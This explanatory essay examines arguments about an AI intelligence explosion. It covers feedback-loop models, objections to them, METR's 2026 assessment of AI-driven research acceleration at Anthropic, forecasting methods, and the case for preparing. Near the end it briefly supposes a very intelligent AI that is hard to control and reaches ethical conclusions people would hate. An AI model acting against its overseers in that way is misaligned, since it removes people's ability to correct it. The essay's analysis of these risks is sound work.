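Davidson and colleagues describe three feedback loops, in which AI could write better software, design better chips, or, with robots, build and run chip factories. They expect companies to automate this work in that order, because software work is entirely virtual and AI companies already have the data for it, whereas making chips involves many different physical tasks.

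| Loop | Main delay | Chance that this loop alone accelerates | Chance together with the earlier loops | Room for growth before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 3 months to train a new system | about 50% | – | 10¹³-fold |
| Chip design | many months to make enough new chips | about 65% | about 75% | a further 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | years to build factories | about 80% | about 90% | a further 10⁵-fold |

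The percentages are the authors' judgements and leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles. The chip-production loop has the best odds because twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many robots and factories, so even a small improvement in robot design pushes it past break-even. It is also the slowest loop. Someone persuaded that software progress would stall therefore has reason to expect a later and more gradual explosion, but not yet to rule one out.

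### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could bring a century's worth of technological progress within ten years even if the software loop were too weak to sustain itself. They use a standard economic model in which technology, *A*, grows at a rate that depends on research effort, *S*:

(dA/dt)/A = α·S^λ·A^(−β)

Here α is a constant. They set λ at 0.75 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so that 100 times as many researchers get only about 30 times as much done. They set β at 2.4 to reflect how much harder research becomes as technology advances. Research effort has grown by roughly 4 per cent a year, and at that rate technology grows by 0.75 × 4/2.4, or 1.25 per cent a year.

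Progress at ten times that pace would require research effort to jump immediately by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or 21.5. Effort would then have to grow 40 per cent a year to make up for the increasing difficulty. After ten years, effort would be about 620 times its original level (21.5 × 1.4¹⁰). If effort instead grew smoothly to that level, it would have to double about once a year.

Their conservative scenario starts when AI systems together do as much research as all human researchers. It assumes that companies can no longer make training runs larger and that there is no software loop. Algorithms still become 2.5 times as efficient each year, and the computing power for running AI systems doubles each year. Together, these gains multiply AI research effort by 5 each year, or by about 10 million over the decade. In the model, this produces more than three hundred years of progress.

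The assumption about algorithms is generous, since past efficiency gains came while training runs were growing rapidly. But even without such gains, the extra computing power would multiply research effort by about 1,000 (2¹⁰), which is still roughly enough. The model's more serious weakness is that it counts only thinking as an input, when research also needs laboratories, equipment and experiments that take time, such as drug trials.

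MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this would slow progress, but not by enough to prevent a century's worth of progress in a decade, partly because overall progress is an average across fields. Mathematics or computational biology could move very quickly while drug development lagged behind. This argument works for fields that are useful on their own, but less well where one field depends on another, because new candidate drugs don't help patients until someone has tested them. The model also counts only inventions, which society may be slow to adopt.

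### Thorstad's objections and the replies to them

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence. He doubts that its intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate, and gives five reasons.

He first argues that very few things grow exponentially or faster for long, so he wants strong evidence before believing that machine intelligence will do so until it is far beyond the human level. One of the models he criticizes, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, has intelligence doubling in 7.5 months, growing a thousandfold within 17.9 months and approaching infinity at 18 months. The best reply is to defend a weaker claim, as Eth and Davidson do when they give about even odds that *r* will stay above 1 for some time. They also estimate that software efficiency was already doubling about every six months in early 2025. At that pace, it would grow a thousandfold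 in five years without accelerating.

Thorstad's next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it led to less than one. He argues that the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with AI would not prevent it. Defenders agree, and *r* already accounts for it, since each doubling of efficiency needs more research than the one before at any value of *r*. Progress can still speed up if the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty. Thorstad's leading example, computer chips, counts against him here, because chip research became much harder yet its returns stayed well above break-even. Eth and Davidson report that each doubling of cumulative research spending on hardware has halved the cost of computing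 five to seven times, though they think this estimate may be somewhat too high.

The third objection is that bottlenecks would limit the speed-up. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest can't be sped up, the process becomes only ten times faster. Eth and Davidson point out that researchers can move to wherever the bottleneck is. Once AI does 95 per cent of the tasks, people can concentrate on the other 5 per cent, which then get 20 times as much human effort. Moving people doesn't help when the bottleneck is the months a new system takes to train. Companies could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training, however. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90 per cent as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months. But that would leave fewer gains for making the systems better, and nobody knows whether *r* would stay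 above 1.

Thorstad also expects physical limits to stop the growth. The smallest transistors are only about ten atoms wide, denser chips are hard to keep from overheating, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. These are good reasons to expect hardware progress to slow, but the software loop runs on existing chips. Software also seems to have a lot of room to improve. Eth and Davidson estimate that a human brain performs around 10²⁴ operations by adulthood, while developers were using close to 10²⁶ to train the largest AI systems in early 2025. This suggests that AI could learn far more efficiently than it does, although estimates of the brain's computing power are very rough. Thorstad is right that the growth would eventually end, but it could end well above human level.

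His last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear improvements in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 million-fold, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

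The objection depends partly on the scale used to measure progress. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and a player rated 400 points above an opponent is a ten-to-one favourite, so steady gains in rating mean exponentially better odds. Eth and Davidson don't measure intelligence. They count software as twice as good when it helps AI research as much as running twice as many copies of the old software would. This answers the objection for the feedback loop itself, but makes it harder to say what the loop would produce. Ten doublings by this measure might produce a mind far beyond any human, or only the equivalent of a thousand times as many competent researchers.

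### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Computing power for experiments is the bottleneck that researchers argue about most. Researchers test ideas by training AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10 per cent of its research computing power on final training runs and the rest on experiments. If the number of chips were fixed, millions of AI systems doing research would have to share them for experiments, and would also need some of them just to run.

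How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which Nordhaus also used in his tests. Suppose research labour and computing power for experiments count equally, and labour grows a thousandfold while computing power stays the same. Effective research effort would rise about 270-fold with an elasticity of 2 and about 32-fold with an elasticity of 1. With an elasticity of 0.5 it would not quite double, however many more AI researchers were added.

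Eth and Davidson think researchers could find ways around the shortage. More efficient algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. Researchers could also choose experiments more carefully, check them for errors beforehand and stop them as soon as the result was clear. They can also learn about large systems from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of its GPT-4 model from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

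These savings would help much less if useful experiments had to grow along with the best systems, as Eth and Davidson acknowledge. Once the leading systems are vastly larger than GPT-3, an experiment on the scale of GPT-3 may not show much about them. There is some evidence for this concern. One of the studies that Cunningham and colleagues list found that algorithms improved about 1.5-fold a year for small systems and 2.5-fold for the largest. If the most valuable improvements only work at large scale, researchers limited to small experiments will miss them. Researchers may also have found easy improvements each time they got more computing power, and those improvements would stop coming if computing power stayed fixed.

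Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity in 2025, using changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing power. Both also co-wrote the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which describes the 2025 findings as inconclusive. So there is still no good estimate of the elasticity, on which much of the disagreement depends.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without more human labour or computing power. Their condition for it multiplies three quantities, and acceleration sustains itself only if the product is more than 1:

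returns to research × effect of AI ability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI ability

The returns to research play the same role as *r*. The other two quantities are elasticities, meaning the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1 per cent. Eth and Davidson test whether *r* is above 1, which in effect assumes that AI does all the research and that doubling software efficiency doubles research effort. While people still do much of the work, an improvement in AI adds less to research effort. If *r* is 1.2 but each 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds only 0.5 per cent to research effort, the product is 0.6, which is below 1, so the acceleration fades.

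The authors measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. From reports of how much AI speeds up engineers' work, they estimate that the actual gain per point has been about 9 per cent since coding agents (AI systems that write and run software) became available, or about 60 per cent of the required strength. In their model, a feedback loop that stayed at this strength would still make steady progress about 2.5 times as fast as without it (1/(1 − 0.6)).

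The 9 per cent figure is uncertain, partly because faster engineering may not speed up research equally. The leading systems may also be best at the easiest parts of research. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare these systems to robots that help pick apples, after several researchers remarked that AI contributes to advanced research but takes only the low-hanging fruit.

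A test by METR, a non-profit organization that evaluates AI systems, fits this description. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, competitors had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1 per cent improvement took people about 16 hours, most of it spent on ideas that failed. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*, six AI models started from an already highly optimized version, with up to $10,000 of computing power, and made only small contributions. The test was hard because the easy improvements were gone, but an intelligence explosion would require AI to keep finding improvements long after that point.

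Cunningham and colleagues also explain how the loop could pass the threshold and then stall. Suppose a system depends on two algorithms that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that algorithm infinitely efficient, the total computing power needed would only halve. AI is likely to help most where it can check results easily, such as when making existing systems run faster, and least in designing new kinds of system. The result might be a temporary burst of growth, or rapid progress confined to narrow skills such as optimizing code, with little effect on the wider economy.

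Revenue could also strengthen the loop. More capable AI brings in money that companies can spend on more chips, which relieves the shortage of computing power for experiments. This can happen within a single company long before AI noticeably affects national output. But computing power may not keep growing as fast as it has, because electricity and capital are limited.

In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors describe the calibration as very loose and a first draft. They don't consider the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The paper reports that the gain in research productivity per point has been rising, so the loop could become self-sustaining even though it was below the threshold when measured.

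## Judging how soon a fast transition could come

Most of the evidence about the feedback loop comes from research that people did without much help from AI. By 2026 AI companies were using their own systems throughout their research, so it became possible to check whether progress had sped up. Anyone who thinks the pace has already doubled will expect later steps sooner. Forecasters also disagree about which event they are dating, and some past forecasts were too early and others too late.

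### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, from 12 August to 29 October, putting in about as much time as two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal records, including test scores for unreleased models, staff numbers and the computing power used for training. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude models for free. As Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's own scores for them.

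Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Their estimate covers only "well-specified tasks", which have a clear goal and a result that is easy to check, and they said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

The main public evidence that AI progress is speeding up comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

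METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the current acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of it, perhaps about 80 per cent. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, then without AI's help Anthropic would still be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

People were still running the research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". In passages quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR also reported no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it got more detailed data.

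Outsiders can't check much of the assessment. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full, he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

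Seeing the missing evidence might not settle the question, because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. Bot Mutiny also reports that one member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed this person's work.

### What the figure of 1.9 depends on

The index uses a statistical method from educational testing, which *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes. Each model has an ability, *C*, and each test has a difficulty, *D*. The model's expected score on the test is

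1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where α describes how sharply the test separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of the test scores 50 per cent. Fitting all the abilities and difficulties together makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test.

On this scale, going from 95 to 98 per cent on a test takes about eight times as large a gain in ability as going from 50 to 53 per cent. Anthropic's models were getting close to full marks on more and more of its tests, so the results depend increasingly on what the analyst assumes about the hardest questions. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty is distributed, its estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 leaves out this uncertainty because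 it covers only the error in each model's score.

The result also depends on the date at which the analyst tests for a change. Analysts usually fit one straight line to the scores before that date and another to the scores after it, then divide the second slope by the first. Anthropic did this in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview. With the change placed at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86-fold. Moving the change one model later, to Opus 4.6, gave a rise from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or 4.28-fold, because so few models came after that date that a single strong one largely determined the second slope.

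METR had more models to work with because, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October. This is why METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Growth also stayed fast for several models in a row, which makes a one-time jump less likely.

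When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR said this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, which would make the later rise look too steep, or because its models are less closely tuned to the tests than competitors' models. Either way, 1.9 is a poor estimate for the industry as a whole.

A single score can also miss the skills that matter most for AI research. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi discusses Model 2, one of the unreleased models. It scored only 1.5 points above the best earlier model, about a month's progress, but did far better than Mythos Preview on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers. thezvi guesses that Anthropic built it mainly for internal work and did not give it many general skills. The index could overstate progress too, because it favours tasks with checkable answers. Chan and Huamani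 report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define.

### Why other measurements show less

The public version of the index has risen steadily. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The best score rose from 150 with OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with its GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. This is at most a slight acceleration, not a doubling of the pace.

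Both results can be right, because the public index tracks the best model from any company. If Anthropic started behind OpenAI and then caught up, its own rate of progress could double while the best score kept rising as fast as before. The public index also leaves out unreleased models, and Anthropic's version relies mostly on internal tests, so points on the two indexes are not exactly equivalent.

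In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the forum writer nostalgebraist uses this difference to question METR's explanation. The best public score began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, which they train by trial and error to work through a problem before answering. But nearly all of the change came from OpenAI. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. Nobody attributes OpenAI's acceleration to AI assistance, since AI agents were not good enough then. So nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's acceleration a year later should not have the same cause.

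METR accepts part of this, since it thinks causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic apparently thought so too at the time. The forum user andsoitis posted a company text, probably about Mythos Preview, that attributes the gains to specific advances human researchers made without meaningful help from AI. But METR claims that AI had become the main cause by October 2026.

If reasoning training caused the change, Anthropic's scores should keep rising along a straight line, and OpenAI's should not speed up a second time. If AI assistance is now the main cause, scores should rise ever more steeply at any company that uses it heavily. The public data up to September 2026 fit nostalgebraist's explanation better. METR saw internal evidence that might favour its own explanation, but most of that evidence is not public. The doubling at Anthropic is therefore better supported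 than METR's account of what caused it.

A total can also grow at an increasing rate even if none of its parts does. Todd shows this in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* with the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. The combined growth rate rose largely because Anthropic's share of the total was increasing.

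Anthropic's public statements were more cautious than METR's. According to Brinsa, the company said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. In the private version of the same document, it put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that document. In September, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the technical document for its Opus 5.5 model. These figures conflict less than their wording suggests, since they all lie within METR's range. Anthropic also had a reason to avoid saying "2", because a doubling of the pace is one of the warning thresholds in its safety policy.

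The writer Ramez Naam makes a broader objection in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), arguing that OpenAI's results on real research tasks from inside the company have stayed flat while its models improved on other tests. This counts against an imminent explosion, since these tasks are much closer to AI research than most tests are. Still, AI can speed up a research team a good deal by writing code and running experiments, even while it fails at the problems that hold up the team's best people. Flat results on hard tasks are therefore stronger evidence against AI doing research on its own than against AI helping human researchers.

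### How much faster researchers are working

Anthropic's employees report far larger productivity gains from its models than any measurement shows. In informal polls in October, those who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported with a previous model a few months earlier. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence.

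Even if the figure of 12 were accurate, Anthropic's models would not necessarily be improving 12 times as fast. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour instead of a day still has to wait for computing power to run it, and may learn nothing useful from the result. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that they now tried many more ideas. Presumably they had skipped the less promising ones, so the extra experiments were worth less than average. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up.

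Counting code has similar problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before 2025. The company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. Using this figure, the METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) finds that coding agents alone at least doubled researchers' output in every economic model he tried, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the assumption about quality is doubtful when a machine can produce unlimited code.

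In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people how AI tools had changed the value of their work. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question, while the median for speed was 3 times. Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. Value rises less than speed because people use AI for tasks they would not otherwise have bothered to do.

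An experiment would be better than a survey, but experiments have become difficult to run. METR started a new one with software developers in August 2025, but the results are unreliable for reasons METR (2026) explains. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who relied on it most were probably the most likely to stay away, which would make the measured benefit too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who applied.

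Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a useful way to interpret such claims. A fourfold productivity gain could mean that AI is as useful to Anthropic as having all its technical staff work four times as fast without AI, including in meetings, reading and deciding what to try next. The author thought a gain that large was very unlikely, but would have expected a much earlier transition if convinced of it. *My picture of the present in AI*, also from spring 2026, puts the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of the year.

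Anthropic also estimates the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision, in what it calls the R&D Automation Index. The estimate rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Claude did the ratings itself, which is a weakness.

The date at which these figures would reach 100 per cent depends almost entirely on the choice of curve. A straight line from 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August reaches 50 per cent in February 2027 and 100 per cent in early 2028. An S-curve through the same two points passes 50 per cent as early as October 2026. thezvi quotes a forecast by Benjamin Todd, based on Anthropic's internal data, that Claude would lead most of the research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The remaining work is likely to be harder. Anthropic says Claude still has large gaps in its judgement about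 which goals to pursue, and choosing goals is a large part of leading research.

The pace of progress could double without the feedback loop having become self-sustaining. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, a loop with 60 per cent of the strength needed to sustain itself would lead to steady progress about 2.5 times as fast as with no loop. METR's estimate is below that. Determining whether the loop is self-sustaining would require knowing whether the pace is still rising and whether it would keep rising without more staff and chips.

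### What the forecasts put dates on

Forecasters usually predict the dates of events that might lead to a singularity, rather than the date of the singularity itself. These events differ so much that two people can give dates decades apart without disagreeing about AI.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed story in which AI becomes a superhuman programmer in March 2027 and superintelligent by the end of that year. The group presented it as a plausible scenario, and most of its authors expected these events somewhat later. The group's more recent forecasts are about when there will be an "automated coder", meaning AI good enough that an AI company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to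 mid-2028.

Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has questions on when two kinds of general AI will arrive. To count as "weakly general", a single system has to pass a typed conversation test, do well on a language puzzle and a school mathematics exam, and learn an old video game. For the other question, a system has to pass a much harder conversation test and be able to assemble a model car from instructions. In July 2026 the median forecasts for the two were about four years apart.

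The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts and a group of "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting contests. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms a top professional in every occupation that is not mainly physical. The experts gave such AI an 80 per cent chance of arriving before 2100, and their median date, assuming it does, was 2050. Together, these answers imply a chance of only about 40 per cent that it arrives by 2050.

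AI Impacts ran the largest survey of AI researchers in October 2023, with 2,778 respondents. Some estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave an even chance of this by 2047. Others estimated when every occupation would become fully automatable, and their combined forecast gave an even chance by 2116. But an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation. The 69-year difference comes from the wording of the question, which makes it hard to put much weight on either answer.

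| Who made the forecast | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | An AI company would sooner lose its programmers than its AI | mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes four fairly easy tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI outperforms top professionals at all mainly non-physical work (if before 2100) | 2047 |
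| Expert panel, spring 2026 | The same | 2050 |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Every occupation is fully automatable | 2116 |

Some of the difference in the table is real disagreement. Forecasts of an automated coder in 2028 and general AI in 2050 are compatible unless automating programming leads to an intelligence explosion within a year or two. The AI Futures Project expects something like that, while many of the experts evidently do not. For them, the disputes over *r* and over experiments matter more than when AI masters programming.

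The forecast date also depends on how reliable the AI has to be. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long they would take a skilled person. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that this model's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at a success rate of 50 per cent, but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. That gap is about 3.4 doublings. If time horizons double every seven months, as in METR's original study, a forecaster who requires 80 per cent reliability should expect AI to reach a given task length two years later than one who accepts 50 per cent. If they double every four months, the delay would be a little over a year.

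Neither success rate shows when AI could replace a researcher. When METR's study came out, many people took it to mean that general AI was five years away. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* objected that the study provided little evidence about general AI and, if anything, counted against the most aggressive forecasts.

Interviews can explain the reasoning behind a forecast better than a median can. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen described roughly the same sequence, in which AI would first speed up programming, then handle parts of a project while people set the direction, and finally carry out the whole research cycle. They agreed much less about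 what would follow and how soon. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies.

The company researchers know more about what unreleased systems can do, but they also have more reason to believe in their own work. The sample may also lean towards people who take the idea seriously. The interviewers invited 182 researchers, most of whom did not take part, and found seven of the 25 participants by searching for publications on topics such as recursive self-improvement.

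Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep their best research systems for themselves, and a fifth expected public release. The reasons they mentioned for keeping systems private were the advantage over competitors and the shortage of computing power, since chips used to serve customers can't be used for research. Anthropic's three unreleased models fit this prediction. If it holds more widely, people who judge the pace of progress by the systems they can buy will notice a transition late.

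Company targets are a different kind of evidence. The Indian Express notes that OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The target reflects the company's plans and spending, but companies have reasons to announce ambitious goals and often miss them. Thezvi goes further, suggesting that a naive extension of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit a bottleneck. The extension also assumes that AI will move from assisting researchers to replacing them without much delay, and METR's public evidence is thinnest on that point.

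### How earlier forecasts turned out

Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine before 2000 was wrong. Vinge's forecast of 2005 to 2030 is still open, and he deserves some credit for giving a range. By 2026, more than four-fifths of that period had passed without superhuman intelligence, but the shortest current forecasts for its arrival also fall within the remaining years.

Kurzweil's predictions are easier to grade because he made so many. He reviewed 147 of his predictions for 2009 and judged 86 per cent of them correct or essentially correct. For *Assessing Kurzweil Predictions About 2019* (2020), the researcher Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to grade the predictions Kurzweil had made in 1999. They judged more than half of them false and only about a quarter true or partly true. Kurzweil had mostly expected things too soon. He did better on the price of computing than on what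 people would do with it, which supports the criticism that little can be inferred from his curves about how technology enters everyday life.

Forecasters have made the opposite mistake about AI tests by underestimating progress. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt arranged for professional forecasters to predict results on several tests a year ahead. They expected the best model to get about 13 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems, and it got 50 per cent. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters put it at 2.3 per cent and experts at 8.6 per cent, but AI reached that standard in 2025. The institute has since warned that the median expert on its current panel also seems to be substantially underestimating progress.

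These mistakes are compatible with Kurzweil's, because AI has often passed a test years before it could do the job the test was supposed to represent. Forecasts of test results have therefore tended to be too late, and forecasts of changes in society too early. Forecasts of when AI research will be automated fall somewhere between the two, because the research is real work but consists largely of programming and measurable experiments.

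*AI 2027* has been wrong in both directions within two years. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, a forum user, tdko, compared it with the scenario's curve for the length of tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time. The curve reached 4 hours by the end of the year, while GPT-5 reached 25 minutes. tdko did not expect any model to close the gap by then, and was right. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 27 minutes in November, about a ninth of the length on the curve. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's own review, found that measurable progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that speed, the superhuman programmer that the scenario predicts for March 2027 would arrive about a year late.

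By November 2026, thezvi was describing METR's doubling as several months ahead of the scenario. He notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The comparison is inexact because the earlier grading covers test results and the later one covers the pace of research at one company. Still, people who discarded the fast scenario at the end of 2025 had reason to reconsider a year later, and people who adopt it because of METR's report may also have to reconsider.

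### Holding a range of dates

With errors this large on both sides, a single date leaves out most of what a forecaster knows. Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave a 10 per cent chance that machines able to do every task would arrive by 2027, twenty years before the median date of 2047. The median alone omits this earlier possibility, which matters most for anything urgent.

A range of dates is only useful if it refers to one event. For a fast transition, a reasonable choice is the first year in which AI systems do nearly all the AI research at a leading company. This is narrower than general AI and easier to recognize than a singularity. It doesn't assume that an intelligence explosion would follow, which is a separate judgement.

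The next step is to list the main explanations of the evidence and give each a probability. The example below uses three explanations with equal probabilities. The numbers are invented to show the method.

| Explanation of the evidence | Weight | Chance of the event by the end of 2030, if this is right |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistance is driving the acceleration, and it will continue | 1/3 | 80% |
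| Anthropic had a one-time gain from better training, and progress will be steady | 1/3 | 40% |
| AI will keep improving on tests but stall on the hardest research | 1/3 | 10% |

For someone who can't choose between the three explanations, the overall chance is the average of their three estimates, about 43 per cent.

Listing the explanations also helps in working out how much new evidence should change the forecast. Suppose the chance that OpenAI's models also start improving twice as fast in 2027, with no new training method to account for it, is 60 per cent under the first explanation, 20 per cent under the second and 10 per cent under the third. If this happens, the weights become about 67, 22 and 11 per cent, and the chance of the event by the end of 2030 rises to 63 per cent. If it doesn't, the chance of the event falls to 35 per cent. An observation that is only somewhat more likely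 under one explanation should move the forecast far less, which is a good reason not to rewrite it after every new model.

The forecaster also has to allow for explanations that nobody has listed, by widening the range at both ends and leaving some probability that the event never happens. For example, governments or the companies themselves might deliberately slow the work down, and most of these forecasts contain little about how likely that is.

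## Deciding whether an uncertain forecast justifies preparation

People often buy insurance against events that will probably never happen, such as a house fire. Whether preparing for a fast AI transition makes sense depends on how likely a loss is, how large it would be, what the preparation costs and how much of the loss it would prevent.

### The case in four premises

People who want to prepare without claiming to know the future usually reason roughly like this:

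1. The chance of a fast transition in the next few decades is not negligible.
2. Its effects could be very large and hard to reverse.
3. Some preparations take longer than the warning people are likely to get.
4. Some preparations are cheap, or would be useful even if the transition never came.

They conclude that it is worth starting on some preparations now.

David Wood, who chairs the discussion group London Futurists, makes this case at length in his 2022 book *The Singularity Principles* (Transpolitica), which is also the source of the thought experiment about the nuclear bomb. In the chapter *The Singularitarian Stance*, he argues that AI with human-level general intelligence is possible and could arrive within a few decades. He expects it to change human life fundamentally and to be very hard to control. He thinks the result could be terrible or wonderful, and does not claim to know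 which.

Wood begins his argument for the first premise by saying that nobody knows how general intelligence arises in the brain, so nobody knows how much work remains. Transpolitica's *The question of urgency* describes a hypothetical case in which researchers agree that AI still lacks seven abilities and have an idea for supplying one of them. That ability may be harder to supply than they thought, they may supply it and have six left, or the same idea may also supply several of the others. Wood also cites the physicist Lord Kelvin, who told a newspaper in 1902 that no aeroplane would ever be practically successful. In 1919 two pilots flew nonstop across the Atlantic.

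Kelvin's mistake shows that an eminent expert can be wrong about what is impossible, but it is weak evidence that general AI is likely, because Wood could have picked other cases in which the sceptics were right. An event that nobody can rule out may still have only a one-in-a-million chance of happening. The first premise therefore needs probabilities, and Wood suggests about 10 per cent by 2030 and 50 per cent by 2050, which is within the range of current forecasts.

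To support the second premise, Wood compares general AI to the human species, whose intelligence gave it control over the fate of other species. He doesn't expect a very intelligent machine to be good automatically, because intelligent people often behave badly and a machine might reach ethical conclusions that people would hate. It might also have defects, or its builders might have prevented it from refusing harmful orders.

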